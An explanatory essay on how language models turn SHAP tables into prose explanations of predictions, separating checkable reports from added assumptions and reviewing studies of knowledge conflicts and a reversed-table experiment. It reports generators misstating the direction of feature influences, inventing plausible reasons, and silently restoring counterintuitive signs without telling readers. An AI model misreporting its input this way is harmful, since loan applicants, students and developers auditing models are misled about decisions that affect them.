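# Separating faithful reporting from injected assumptions in AI-generated explanations

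## How a prediction becomes a written explanation

A language model explaining a prediction about a football team might write that the team's many fouls lowered its chance of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) use this example in *How good is my story?* to separate two kinds of statement. The first part is a report, since anyone can check the effect of fouls on the prediction in the table of numbers that the language model received with its instructions. The reason given after "because" is an assumption that the language model supplied from its training, and the table contains no evidence for or against it.

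These explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model produced a given output. They involve two models. The prediction model predicts, for example, that a borrower will default or that a student will pass. The generator is a language model that turns a technical explanation of that prediction into readable prose, called a narrative. A reported claim is a statement in the narrative that a reader can check against the generator's input. An assumption is a piece of general knowledge that the generator adds and that a reader can't check against that input. The narrative rarely marks where one ends and the other begins, and in the football sentence only the word "because" separates them.

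### From a prediction to SHAP values

The process begins with a prediction model and a single case. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a football team would produce the Man of the Match, whether a borrower was a good credit risk and whether a student would pass. For each case, the model outputs a probability. A reader cannot tell from the probability alone which facts about the case produced it.

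SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the most common way of filling that gap for data in table form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it, borrowing from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from a baseline, the average prediction when nothing about the case is known. It then reveals the case's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. How far a feature moves it usually depends on which features came earlier, so the method averages over all possible orders. The result is one SHAP value per feature, positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. These values always satisfy

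prediction = baseline + sum of all SHAP values.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two conditions: a missing feature is assigned zero, and the number assigned to a feature may not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that, for a given way of handling unknown features, only one set of numbers meets all three conditions.

A hypothetical example, used again below, shows the arithmetic. A model predicts whether a student will pass a course, and its baseline is a 0.60 chance of passing.

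| Feature | This student's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 2 | −0.14 |
| Absences | 12 | −0.06 |
| Study time | 3 | +0.04 |
| Going out | 5 of 5 | +0.02 |
| All other features | (various) | −0.03 |

The prediction is 0.60 − 0.14 − 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.43. The value for going out is positive on purpose, though it may look odd. A prediction model learns whatever patterns its training data contain, and some of them contradict common sense.

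### From the table to the narrative

The generator needs more than a list of SHAP values. In the setup of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, each row of the input table gives a feature's name, its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average over the training data and a short description. One row of their football table gives 8 attempts on goal against an average of 12.3, with a SHAP value of −0.051. The average lets the generator write that the number of attempts was low. (The student table above omits averages for brevity.) The rows are sorted by absolute SHAP value, largest first, so a strong negative influence ranks above a weak positive one, and the table stops after the four most important features. Because a shortened table no longer adds up to the prediction, the constructed student table has a row for everything else.

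The prompt contains the table, a statement of the goal, a description of the dataset, a summary of how SHAP works and the predicted probability. Its format rules require a coherent story of about ten sentences, without lists. Among its content rules, one tells the generator to make clear each feature's rank and the direction of its influence, and another tells it to insert short suggestions as to why a feature could have contributed in that way. The first calls for reported claims and the second for assumptions, so the assumptions in this pipeline are deliberate. A feature that raises the chance of passing lowers the chance of failing, so the sign of its SHAP value depends on which outcome is being explained. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore supply SHAP values for one outcome only and have the generator describe every influence relative to it.

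Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a similar pipeline for people who have received an unfavourable decision. Their generator receives SHAP values for only the top three features, but it also receives the person's wider profile, with averages or distributions for the people the model accepted. It is not allowed to include SHAP values in the text. A refused loan applicant reads that a 48-month loan was the strongest factor and that approved applicants borrow for around 18 months on average. The applicant learns how much the loan's length mattered only from wording such as "most influential".

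Earlier systems simply restated the table in sentences. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call the result a description. For example, the most important feature is the credit amount, with a contribution of +0.13, the second is age, with −0.12, and so on. A description is easy to check, but readers have to work out for themselves how the features relate to one another. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, considered SHAP output too technical for most of the people it concerns. They asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made its prediction. Lay readers mostly found the stories convincing, though one data scientist objected that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

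The SHAP values in the table measure how much each feature moved the prediction, but not why. The fouls in the football example would get the same negative value if voters disliked rough play, if losing teams tended to foul more, or if the training data happened to contain a few rough teams that won nothing. The value also doesn't show what would happen if the team fouled less. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods measure associations, and that reading them as causal effects requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which studies seldom state. So when a generator has to say why a feature mattered, it must usually add information that its input doesn't contain.

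For the constructed student, suppose that the generator writes this:

> The model gives this student a 43% chance of passing. The most important factor is the student's 2 past failures, which lowered the chance because gaps in earlier material make later material harder to follow. The second is going out, which the student does very often (5 out of 5) and which lowered the chance because late nights cut into study. The student's 10 absences also lowered it because missed lessons are hard to make up. Last, the student's study time raised the chance.

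It reads well. It also contains several mistakes, which a reader without the table has no means of noticing.

### Three questions of correctness

Whether such a text is correct breaks down into three questions:

- Does the table describe the prediction model correctly?
- Does the narrative describe the table correctly?
- Are the added claims true of the world?

Comparing the narrative with the table is the most mechanical of these checks. The narrative gives 10 absences instead of 12, and it shows going out lowering the chance, although in the table it raises the chance slightly. It also ranks going out second, though it has the smallest influence of the four features, which puts absences and study time each one place too low. Study time appears without a number, so its value can't be checked. Real output can contain similar errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and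 Martens, 2026) includes a narrative about a student in which going out has the value 5 instead of 4, weekend drinking has the wrong sign, and going out and past failures have swapped ranks. The worst mistake in the constructed narrative is that going out lowers the chance. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement like this, which sounds reasonable but contradicts the table, a plausible falsehood.

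The added claims need a different kind of evidence. The constructed narrative gives reasons for the influence of failures, going out and absences, but none for study time. Checking whether late nights cut into study would require research on students rather than the table. That claim may well be true, but the sentence containing it would still be wrong, because going out raised this student's predicted chance. Even a true reason attached to a correct report can mislead. Missed lessons may be hard to make up, but this does not show that the prediction model relies on absences for that reason. The model has only a column of numbers, and absences could just as well stand in for illness or trouble at home.

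Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement between the narrative and the data that the generator received. They generally assume that the SHAP table is correct, as do He and Martens, and Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the SHAP output as the ground truth. This is a sensible way to isolate the generator's mistakes. But a narrative that matches its table describes the prediction model faithfully only if the table does, and there are several reasons to doubt that a SHAP table always describes its model well.

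SHAP values depend on choices the user rarely sees. To calculate an expected prediction when some features are unknown, the method can fill them in from a background sample without regard to the known features, or it can average only over cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the features are statistically independent. Absences and past failures are probably correlated, so one student could have two different and equally legitimate SHAP tables. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

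Chance can also affect the calculation. With 16 features, an exact computation has to consider 32,768 subsets for each feature, so general-purpose SHAP software works from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran such software on the same trained model and the same refused loan application. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. A narrative could match either run's table perfectly, but the applicant would get quite different advice depending on which run it described. This should affect the narrative studies described above less, because they used a version of SHAP made for tree-based models, which does not rely on the same sampling.

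A more basic criticism is that even exact Shapley values may not measure what people mean by importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advised against using them outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can receive a non-zero value while a relevant one receives zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. Whenever the first is 1, the output is 1. When the first is 0, the output is −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1.

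Suppose both features are 1. The output is then 1, and changing the second feature alone cannot alter it. With all four combinations equally likely, the baseline is 0.75. Revealing the first feature first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and revealing the second then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second feature raises it by 0.5, to 1.25, and the first lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.25. A narrative that followed this table faithfully would be wrong about which feature mattered.

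How damaging this is depends on what the reader wants the numbers to measure. The zero is arithmetically correct, because SHAP values measure shifts in the expected prediction, and here an upward shift and an equal downward shift average to zero. Létoffé and colleagues instead want to know which features guarantee the prediction, and a loan applicant who reads that a feature "did not matter" will most likely take it in that sense. The researchers also built a corrected score and compared its top-five rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Because the comparison is with their own alternative, it does not settle how often SHAP misleads people in practice. It does suggest that the ranking a generator receives can depend heavily on which definition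 of importance was used, and the input table does not record that definition.

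## Deciding which statements are reports and which are assumptions

A sentence in a narrative usually makes several claims, and they can need different evidence. In the constructed student narrative, for example, the sentence about past failures gives their number, rank and direction of influence, all of which the input table confirms, but also gives a reason that the table can't confirm. A single label for the whole sentence would be wrong for part of it.

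### A sorting procedure

Three steps sort the claims:

1. Split each sentence into claims that can be true or false separately. Keep hedges such as "may" or "probably" attached to their claims.
2. For each claim, look for something in the generator's input that confirms or contradicts it.
3. If the input does neither, ask whether the claim is about the world or about the prediction model.

Reported claims are either accurate reports, which the input confirms, or misreports, which it contradicts. If the input neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the claim is an assumption if it is about the world and an unsupported model claim if it is about the prediction model. The table below applies these labels to claims from the student narrative and, in the last row, to a claim that a generator might easily add.

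| Claim | Input | Label | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student has 2 past failures | Confirms | Accurate report | Input table |
| The student has 10 absences | Contradicts (12) | Misreport | Input table |
| Going out lowered the chance | Contradicts (+0.02) | Misreport | Input table |
| Late nights cut into study | Neither | Assumption | Research on students |
| The model treats going out as a sign of low motivation | Neither | Unsupported model claim | Experiments on the prediction model |

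Splitting an explanation into claims takes judgement. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who evaluates free text has to decide which claims to judge, and that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". "Late nights may have cut into study" is still an assumption, but a weaker one than "Late nights cut into study". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model to do the splitting.

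In the second step, the input means everything in the prompt, including the feature descriptions and the predicted probability. A claim also counts as confirmed if it follows from the input by logic or arithmetic. "Past failures mattered more than twice as much as absences" is an accurate report because 0.14 is more than twice 0.06, although no row states the comparison. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) reconstruct from an AI agent's log which parts of a task the agent has completed, and they mark a part as satisfied only if they can point to a supporting entry. An annotator of narratives can likewise count a claim as confirmed only after naming the row that confirms it, however obvious the claim seems.

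Some added claims are about the particular case rather than general knowledge, such as "The student was often ill this year." This claim fits best with the assumptions, because the evidence for it, like that for general claims, lies outside both the input and the prediction model. It deserves a separate note, though, because it would have to be checked against the school's records rather than research on students.

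### Hard cases

"The student has an above-average number of absences" is a report only if the generator received the average. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supply the averages, so a reader can check such a claim. The constructed student table doesn't include them, so the same words would be an assumption there. The comparison also has to match the number supplied. An average over the training data may not hold for students in general, and it doesn't show how many absences most students have. If five students have 0, 1, 1, 2 and 26 absences, the average is 6, so the student with 2 is below average but has more absences than three of the other four students.

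A football narrative in the study by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calls the positive contribution of two goals "logical" because scoring is a key factor in a team's performance. "Logical" is an evaluation, and neither the table nor any experiment could show it to be false, so it falls outside the four labels. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a "No-Fact" class for sentences in machine-written summaries that convey no factual content, and evaluations can go into a similar class. The reason given for the evaluation is still an assumption and needs its own label.

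"Studying more would raise your chance" is harder to classify because "your chance" has two meanings. If it means the predicted chance, the sentence is about the prediction model, and the SHAP value of +0.04 for study time does not support it. That value reflects the difference between knowing and not knowing this student's current study time, but the sentence is about a longer study time. Decision trees split features at thresholds, so raising study time from 3 to 4 might cross none of them and leave the prediction at 43%. If "your chance" means the real chance of passing, the sentence is a causal assumption, and testing it would take something like a trial of extra study hours. Most readers will also take the sentence as advice, which involves a further judgement about whether the effort is worthwhile. Unless the context makes the meaning clear, an annotator should record both factual readings.

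A narrative may also mention a feature for which the generator received no SHAP value. Suppose it adds that poor health lowered the student's chance (one audit found narratives that cited a student's health as a cause). He and Martens count any feature missing from the SHAP table as a faithfulness problem. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave a feature out of their accuracy scores if the prediction model doesn't use it at all. The sorting procedure separates three situations:

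- Health is one of the model's features but fell outside the top four. The input doesn't show its direction, so the claim is an unsupported model claim. Someone with access to the model could compute the missing value.
- The narrative calls health a main reason. If the table lists the four largest SHAP values, health can have moved the prediction by 0.02 at most, and the claim is a misreport.
- The prompt lists all the model's features and health is not among them. Any statement that health moved the prediction is then a misreport.

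### Claims about the prediction model

The sentence "The model has learned that failures signal weak foundations" fits neither label. It resembles a report because it is about the model, and an assumption because many people believe that failures signal weak foundations. Nothing in the table contradicts the sentence, so nobody has shown that it is a misreport. Research on students can't settle whether it is true either, since failures might really signal weak foundations while the model relies on them for another reason.

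A separate label has a practical use. With only two labels, an annotator would probably file the sentence under assumptions. A checker would then ask whether failures signal weak foundations, find good evidence that they do, and approve the sentence, and nobody would have examined the words "the model has learned".

The evidence has to come from the prediction model. A developer could change the number of failures in this student's row to 0, 1 and 3 and record each prediction. That would show how the prediction depends on failures for this student, but not what failures stand for. "Weak foundations" is not a column in the data, so the developer has to work out what the claim implies for columns that do exist. If the data include earlier grades, for example, failures should affect the prediction less for students whose grades show a firm grasp of the material. A smaller effect for those students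 would be consistent with the claim, though perhaps also with other explanations, while an equal effect would count against it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests of this kind for language models that explain their own decisions. It uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the model's actual decision process, so an explanation is unfaithful if it credits a prediction to certain inputs and the prediction stays the same when a tester masks them. According to the paper, such tests can fail because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when a comma is removed, or answer from background knowledge after the relevant words are gone. A trained random forest is easier to test because it returns the same output for the same row and has no background knowledge. Two of the paper's objections still apply.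 Masking assumes that each input contributes independently, which is often untrue, and altered inputs can be unnatural. For example, a student with three past failures and top grades throughout may resemble nobody in the training data, so the model's output for that row would reveal little about how it treats real students.

### Contradicted and unverifiable statements in summarisation

Earlier research on automatic summarisation faced a similar sorting problem. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summaries came from BBC journalists and from four automatic systems, each of which summarised every article. The researchers called unsupported content a hallucination, which was intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article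 and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) worded the distinction differently. They called output intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples, the source is a table of basketball results that shows a team with 18 wins and 5 losses. Giving the team's record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that the team has won six of its last seven games is an extrinsic one.

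The two wordings can lead to opposite labels. Suppose a narrative says that the student missed lessons because of going out so often. The table includes absences and going out, but not the link between them. The error is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' test, because its material comes from the table, but extrinsic under the test of contradiction, because the table doesn't contradict it. The sorting procedure above uses contradiction because a reader can check a claim against the input but often can't tell where a generator found it.

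Neither wording settles whether an addition is true. In the BBC study, 73.1% of the journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material, and the researchers presumed those summaries to be factual. Annotators judged roughly nine in ten or more of the automatic systems' summaries with extrinsic material to be wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by a model called BART. Of these, 55 misrepresented the article and 862 were additions that the article did not support, but about half of the additions, 441, were true. One summary expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader.

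Much of the gap between these results probably comes from what each study judged. The BBC study counted a whole summary as false if one detail was false, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. They also counted an item as false if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it, so the share of items that were true may be somewhat higher than half. Either way, a claim labelled as an assumption may be true or false.

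### Why "hallucination" is too coarse

The vocabulary has since become less settled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers share no definition of hallucination and that most papers report a single undifferentiated error rate. Even "extrinsic" has changed its meaning. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) tests extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the scheme, extrinsic output lacks support in what the model should have learned in pretraining, and intrinsic output lacks support in what the model received with the request. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) restricts "extrinsic" to statements that no external source can verify. The claim that late nights cut into study gets a different answer depending on the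 definition:

| Source | Meaning of "extrinsic" | Is the claim about late nights extrinsic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Yes |
| *HalluLens* | Pretraining knowledge does not support it | No, if the training texts support it |
| *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* | No external source can verify it | No, if research on students can verify it |

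Read literally, the *HalluLens* scheme would even make the claim intrinsic, since nothing in the prompt supports it.

To generate narratives, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a prompt that requests short suggestions about why each feature mattered. If every unverifiable addition is a hallucination, a generator that follows this instruction hallucinates about almost every feature. A count of hallucinations would also combine the kind of suggestion they requested, such as "late nights cut into study", with claims that the table contradicts, such as "going out lowered the chance".

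Liu and colleagues propose to keep the word "hallucination" but require evaluators to state the standard of truth, which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true of the world, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the evaluator's standard. Relative to any standard, a claim is true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations.

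This scheme fits narratives well. If the input table is the standard, "going out lowered the chance" is false and "late nights cut into study" is unknown. If the standard is research on students, the claim about late nights can be checked. Claims about what the model has learned need a third standard, the prediction model itself. Work on summarisation had only the article and the world as standards, which is probably why it has no term for unsupported claims about a model. When common sense conflicts with the table, the table has to take precedence, because the narrative is supposed to explain the prediction. For example, common sense suggests that going out very often harms a student's results, but the table shows that it raised this prediction.

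The taxonomy of Ding and colleagues comes closest to the sorting procedure. They label a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" if the source document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge, and "Fabricated" if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it. For example, one article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Confirming the summary requires knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated. These labels would separate true assumptions from false ones, which is practical for golf records because an annotator can look them up. Whether late nights cut into study is much harder to settle, but an annotator can recognise the claim as an assumption without settling it.

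### Where careful annotators disagree

Annotators can find it harder to agree on how to sort statements than on whether they are true. In the BBC study, three annotators labelled each word of a summary as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged whether whole summaries were factual, it ranged from 0.88 to 0.91. The comparison is not quite fair, because labelling words also required them to decide where each unsupported stretch began and ended. Cao and colleagues, whose annotators sorted ready-made items into four categories, reported agreement of 0.81. Splitting the text before labelling it probably removes some of the disagreement.

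Vague wording causes some of the remaining disagreements between annotators. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran 60 human-written narratives through their automatic check, which flagged 8 for errors in rank or direction. Of those 8, 7 contained either real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to show a rank or direction. For example, one annotator might read "Study time also played a part" as a claim that study time ranked last, while another might find no claim about rank.

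It can also be hard to tell whether a statement restates the input or adds to it. Of 50 "assumptions" that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted from narratives, 3 resembled factual statements about the data. They also remark that many absences imply inconsistent attendance almost by definition. An annotator who agrees will treat "the student attended irregularly" as a paraphrase of the 12 absences. Another may object that the student could have missed 12 consecutive days and attended perfectly otherwise. Expertise also affects these judgments, since a golf fan may not notice that the sentence about Nicklaus needs outside knowledge.

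The word "because" may be the most common source of disagreement between annotators. In "failures lowered the chance because gaps in earlier material make later material harder to follow", one annotator may find a report and an assumption. Another may also find a claim that these gaps are why the model lowered its prediction, and label that claim an unsupported model claim. Both readings are possible because the writer could be offering background or describing how the model works.

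FaithBench, an earlier summarisation benchmark, had a "Questionable" label for cases people might disagree about. Ding and colleagues object that its definition is too vague and subjective for annotators to apply consistently. They use a separate "Ambiguous" label for sentences with several readings and list the label each reading would receive. Fewer than 1% of their summary sentences needed it. Narratives that attach a reason to most features would probably need it far more often.

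## Why generators add assumptions and how these distort the report

Generators add assumptions because their prompts call for them, as in the prompt by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. Van den Bulck and colleagues ask the generator which features were most important "and why", and what the person should do next. They also forbid it to discuss algorithms or the model's internals, so almost the only reasons it can give are about the world.

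The input table lacks the causal links that such reasons need, so the generator supplies them from what it learned in training. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' narrative about the 48-month loan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that longer loans increase the perceived risk of default and that a low checking account balance signals a limited financial cushion. Both statements are assumptions, but neither distorted the report, since the narrative gave the correct value, direction and rank for all three main features. Because it was asked for advice, Claude also recommended a loan closer to 18 months as the best way to improve the applicant's chances, although the table doesn't show what the prediction model would predict for a shorter loan.

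Assumptions do more harm when a feature's influence contradicts common sense. In the constructed student table, going out very often raised the predicted chance of passing by 0.02. A generator explaining this row could report the rise and make up a reason, perhaps that sociable students find people to study with. It could report the rise and admit that no reason is apparent, but it has been prompted to give one. Or it could falsely claim that going out lowers the chance because late nights cut into study, which would read most smoothly.

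### When background knowledge and the input disagree

A knowledge conflict occurs when the information in a model's prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts by pairing questions with passages that answered them, then replacing the answer in each passage with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers mostly tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer from passages, and looked only at questions it had answered correctly before the edit. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on one collection of questions, and in up to 75% after training on another. Larger versions did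 so more often. Among responses to familiar questions that gave either the original or the replacement answer, the original's share rose from under 15% in a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, pointed out that swapping a name in a passage often makes the passage inconsistent. If London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting false answers. One describes the town of Néma as the capital of France, with a royal palace and the seat of government. Models mostly accepted such a passage when it was the only evidence, but tended to keep their original answer when a second passage supported that answer.

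Newer models also follow a single statement that contradicts what they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. These shares fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, and the models kept that answer more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Instructions had a larger effect. The models almost always followed the document when told to rely on it alone, but followed it in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. A prompt for narratives combines both instructions, because the directions have to come from the table and the reasons from background knowledge.

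How believable the input is also affects how well a model uses it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared passages that agreed with a model's beliefs with passages that contradicted them plausibly or implausibly. For example, a model might believe that debris from an asteroid impact cut the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. In a plausible contradiction, the cause is the gravity of Mars, and in an implausible one it is a dance party. Even when the instructions said to use only the passage, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 percentage points between agreeing and implausible passages. Contradictions had little effect when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

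This suggests that a narrative is more likely to distort a feature's direction of influence than its value, because the generator only has to copy the value but has to fit the direction to a reason, usually in the same sentence. The comparison is loose, because these studies used passages about facts and not SHAP tables. Also, a passage that names the wrong capital is false, but a counterintuitive row in a SHAP table can be a true report about the prediction model. The generator therefore doesn't have to choose between the table and common sense, and it goes wrong by treating a statement about the model as a statement about students.

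Models often don't tell the reader when a document contradicts what the model knows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice tests to five recent models, which added a short justification to each answer. Only about a third of their responses mentioned the contradiction. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the text meant for the user, while Claude did the opposite. Someone who receives a narrative about a refused loan normally sees only the final text.

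Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it follows the prompt or its memory. Most of them have studied attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Earlier studies had sorted some heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads one at a time in a small model, Gemma-2b, and ranked them by how much this changed the model's use of the prompt. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the text contradicting the model's memory was a paragraph instead of a single sentence. Interventions also interfered with one another. Altering three components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but altering ten raised it only to 0.14.

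*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) summarises work by Minder and colleagues that suggests a simpler mechanism. They fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that continuously controls how much a model relies on the prompt. The two results may be compatible, since many heads could feed into one direction. Neither shows what happens inside a generator when it reverses the sign of a SHAP value.

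### The reversed-table experiment

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested narrative generators directly by giving them tables that were deliberately wrong. They reversed the order of the four listed features and gave each feature the opposite of its original sign. The sizes of the SHAP values stayed where they were, so the top row still had the largest number. Each feature kept its own value, average and description. Applied to the constructed student, the procedure gives this:

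| Rank | Original table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past failures, −0.14 | Going out, −0.14 |
| 2 | Absences, −0.06 | Study time, −0.06 |
| 3 | Study time, +0.04 | Absences, +0.04 |
| 4 | Going out, +0.02 | Past failures, +0.02 |

In the reversed table, past failures and absences help the student, while study time does harm. Only the row for going out has become more intuitive.

The experiment used 20 cases from each of the three datasets (football, credit and students), or 60 narratives per generator. The researchers ran the experiment four times and scored the narratives against the original tables. A generator that followed the reversed tables perfectly would therefore get every sign "wrong", and any sign it got "right" was one it had changed back. The table below also gives the error rates on ordinary tables for comparison. Ranges cover the four runs.

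| Generator | Sign errors on ordinary tables | Original signs restored from reversed tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

The generators restored roughly 15% to 31% of the signs, whereas their usual mistakes alone would have restored about 4% at most. Their errors were mainly in the signs. They still gave at least 97% of the feature values correctly and rarely put the features back in their original order, with at most about 6% of ranks matching the original table.

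These figures alone don't prove that common sense was the cause. A sign has only two possible values, so every mistake restores the original, even one caused by confusion or by wording too vague to show a direction. The researchers therefore pooled 320 narratives about students and checked which features the generators had changed back. Past failures had the highest error rate, which fits the common-sense explanation, since it is hard to see why failing more classes would help. The changes also went in the intuitive direction, with going out a lot, for example, again described as harmful.

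The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the direction of these changes. Whether a feature's value is above or below average largely determines the sign of its original SHAP value. A student with more failures than average almost always had a negative SHAP value for failures, which the reversal made positive, so any error a generator made in the sign had to turn it negative again. The differences between features are better evidence because the design did not fix them in advance. However, the 320 narratives describe the same 20 students, each covered by four generators in four runs, and the researchers call this analysis a first check.

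The generators left most of the reversed signs as they were, so they had to find reasons for claims such as scoring goals reducing a team's chance of an award. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how unexpected a text is, was not consistently higher for these reasons. A developer who relied on such narratives to find faults in a prediction model could thus miss a nonsensical pattern, because the generator might silently correct it or give a reason that makes it sound sensible.

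### Plausible falsehoods in an audit of real decisions

Tables with every sign reversed are an extreme case. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied unaltered tables in a fairness audit of narratives about refused loans, denied promotions, compulsory remedial classes and rejected law school applications. They had five generators explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. The loan and law school data are real records, but they constructed the decisions from a model's predictions. For instance, an employee who the model predicted would leave was treated as having been denied a promotion. As in the reversed-table experiment, a second language model extracted the claims for scoring, and manual checks found few extraction errors.

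The prediction models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, but the generator's prompt could contain them. The researchers compared narratives in which the prompt disclosed the true attributes, withheld them or changed one of them to a different value. The results below are for narratives whose prompt disclosed the true attributes. Prices are per million output tokens (word fragments).

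| Generator | Price | Feature values correct | Directions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large (2025) | $0.75 | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.30 | 95.5% | 71.2% |

All five generators copied feature values well. They differed much more on directions, where accuracy ranged from 71% to 99%. This is the pattern we would expect from the work on knowledge conflicts.

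Most sign errors were plausible falsehoods. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small generators, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o-mini, did this with 51–59% of favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

In the credit data, three values sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These values account for 43% of the sign errors in this dataset, and GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly. Its prompt did include a clue, because over 40% of approved applicants also had a "critical" history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used that figure in one narrative to tell the applicant, correctly, that the history had helped the application. The label itself probably caused some of the errors,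 since a generator could get the direction wrong from the word "critical" alone, without any assumptions about banking.

The clearest reversal involved work experience. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

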